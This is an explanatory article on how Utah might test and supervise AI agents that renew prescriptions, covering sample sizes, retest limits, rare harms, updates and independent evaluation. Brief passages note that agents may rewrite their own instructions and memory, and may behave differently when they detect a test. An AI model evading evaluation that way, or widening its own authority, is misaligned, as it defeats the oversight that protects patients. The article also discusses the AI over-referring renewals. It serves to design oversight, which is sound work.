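If physicians review the first 250 prescription renewals in a drug class and find no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2%. If a share p of renewals causes harm, the chance of seeing none in n independent renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n, and 3/250 is 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would harm 1,200 patients. After 1,250 renewals without harm, the limit falls to 0.24%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 renewals without harm.

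Even this is too generous if the physicians checked each renewal before it went out. The absence of harm would then be the result of the AI and the physician working together, and phase 2 removes the physician's chance to stop a bad renewal. The state needs to count how many recommendations would have caused harm if nobody had intervened.

The 250 renewals may not be independent either. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so the 250 renewals could come from far fewer than 250 patients. The original agreement was better in this respect because it counted patients.

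Grouping drugs can hide risks as well. The agreement's list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. If the state's medication groups follow those classes, a group could pass based on 250 renewals that were nearly all for aspirin.

### When to loosen and when to tighten

A pass mark of 95% agreement with no missed hard stops is much better than an unspecified benchmark, but few of the cases may test the hard stops. If 5% of patients have a condition that should trigger one, 300 cases include only about 15 of them. An AI that catches all 15 could still miss as many as 18% in the long run. Simulated patients could quickly supply hundreds of such cases. For Legion Health's pilot, which renews psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce lists triggers that would be suitable to test, including suicidality and signs of mania.

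The rule should also limit how many times a company can take the test. If physicians agree with an AI 93% of the time and the rule requires 95%, the AI would still pass a single test of 250 cases about 10% of the time. If the company could keep retesting it on new cases, the AI would have almost an even chance of passing within six attempts.

Tightening supervision should need much less evidence than loosening it, since an unnecessary week of close review usually does less damage than a week of bad prescriptions. In Utah's care pathway pilots, a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure sends the whole system back to review of every case, and the company must report the incident within 24 hours. This is sensible if there are enough reviewers. A company that has been checking 10% of its cases would need ten times as much physician time. Unless it has physicians on call or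 pauses new cases, its reviewers will have to rush when careful review matters most.

Severe events will also happen by chance when an agent treats enough people, so the rules need a way for the agent to return to its previous supervision level. It could return once an investigation finds that it wasn't at fault, or once a corrected version passes the tests.

### Rare and severe harms

Random checks often miss rare harms. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous error in two of them. A 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of these errors, and a 5% sample has a 10% chance. If the sample does include an error, the reviewer still has to recognize it.

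Patients' reports can fill some of the gap. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who ends up in the hospital may never tell the company, or may not connect the problem to the renewal. This makes "no serious safety incidents" weaker evidence than it sounds. The state could instead match renewals to hospital and insurance records, with suitable privacy protection. Pooling data from several companies would also help if their systems do similar work.

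Waiting for real cases of the worst harms is unacceptable. Testers can instead simulate emergencies to check whether the agent stops, and study near misses, which are more common than injuries. These methods can reveal a weakness, but they can't establish that the true rate of harm is as low as one in a million. If a harm is irreversible and nobody can test for it well enough, it is safer to keep human approval or prevent the agent from taking that kind of action. Utah's office describes a similar rule for its pilots, requiring more evidence as the risk rises.

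### Testing again after an update

Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which referrals were overly cautious. Removing all the overly cautious referrals would raise the share of requests the AI recommends for renewal from 72% to about 81%. That might be good for patients, but the tested version had referred those extra requests instead of renewing them. The state's office is not rushing the change, and described overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome".

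The agreement provides for regular updates and for feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, but it has no rule that returns the system to phase 1 after an update. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned of such "scope creep" in comments reported by TechTarget, because vendors may be able to make major changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

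Some agents can change without an official update. Shajari points out that an agent may learn new skills or rewrite its own instructions and memory while it works, and argues that it shouldn't automatically keep its old authority afterward. A company would have to prevent such changes between tests or retest these agents on a schedule.

After a small change, a company can avoid repeating the whole test by running the old and new versions on the same stored requests and having people examine only the cases where the responses differ. If the versions disagree on 40 of 2,000 requests, two physicians could review those 40 in an afternoon. This works less well for conversations, since the new version might ask a question that the original patient never answered. It also misses errors that both versions make, so it can show that an update is no worse on the stored requests, but not that either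 version is safe.

### Who should run the tests

The first results from Utah came from physicians working for Doctronic, which can offer its service more cheaply if the state allows less review. That is a good reason for someone else to check the results, though it doesn't make them wrong. Mello criticized the pilot for having no plan for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and outside checks of the company's data, and Mello is now listed as a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

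This is more urgent because the program is growing. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that the state had added three pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. They range from prescription renewals to acne care and postpartum physical therapy. The state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The slides for the medical board mention about 40 more proposals.

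The company still has to do some of the work, because it runs the software and holds the logs. But an outsider should choose which cases to examine, plant the errors, and judge the outcomes without knowing the supervision level. The outsider should also have the right to publish the results, whatever they are. The American Society of Anesthesiologists accepted similar terms when it paid for the comparison of anesthesiologist assistants with nurse anesthetists.

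A regulator like Utah's AI office isn't perfectly neutral either, because it has to both protect the public and foster innovation, and it negotiated the agreements it now evaluates. A simple safeguard would be for the evaluator to send its report to the medical board and the office at the same time. The evaluator should also compare the test results with the agent's ordinary work, because agents may act differently when they detect a test.
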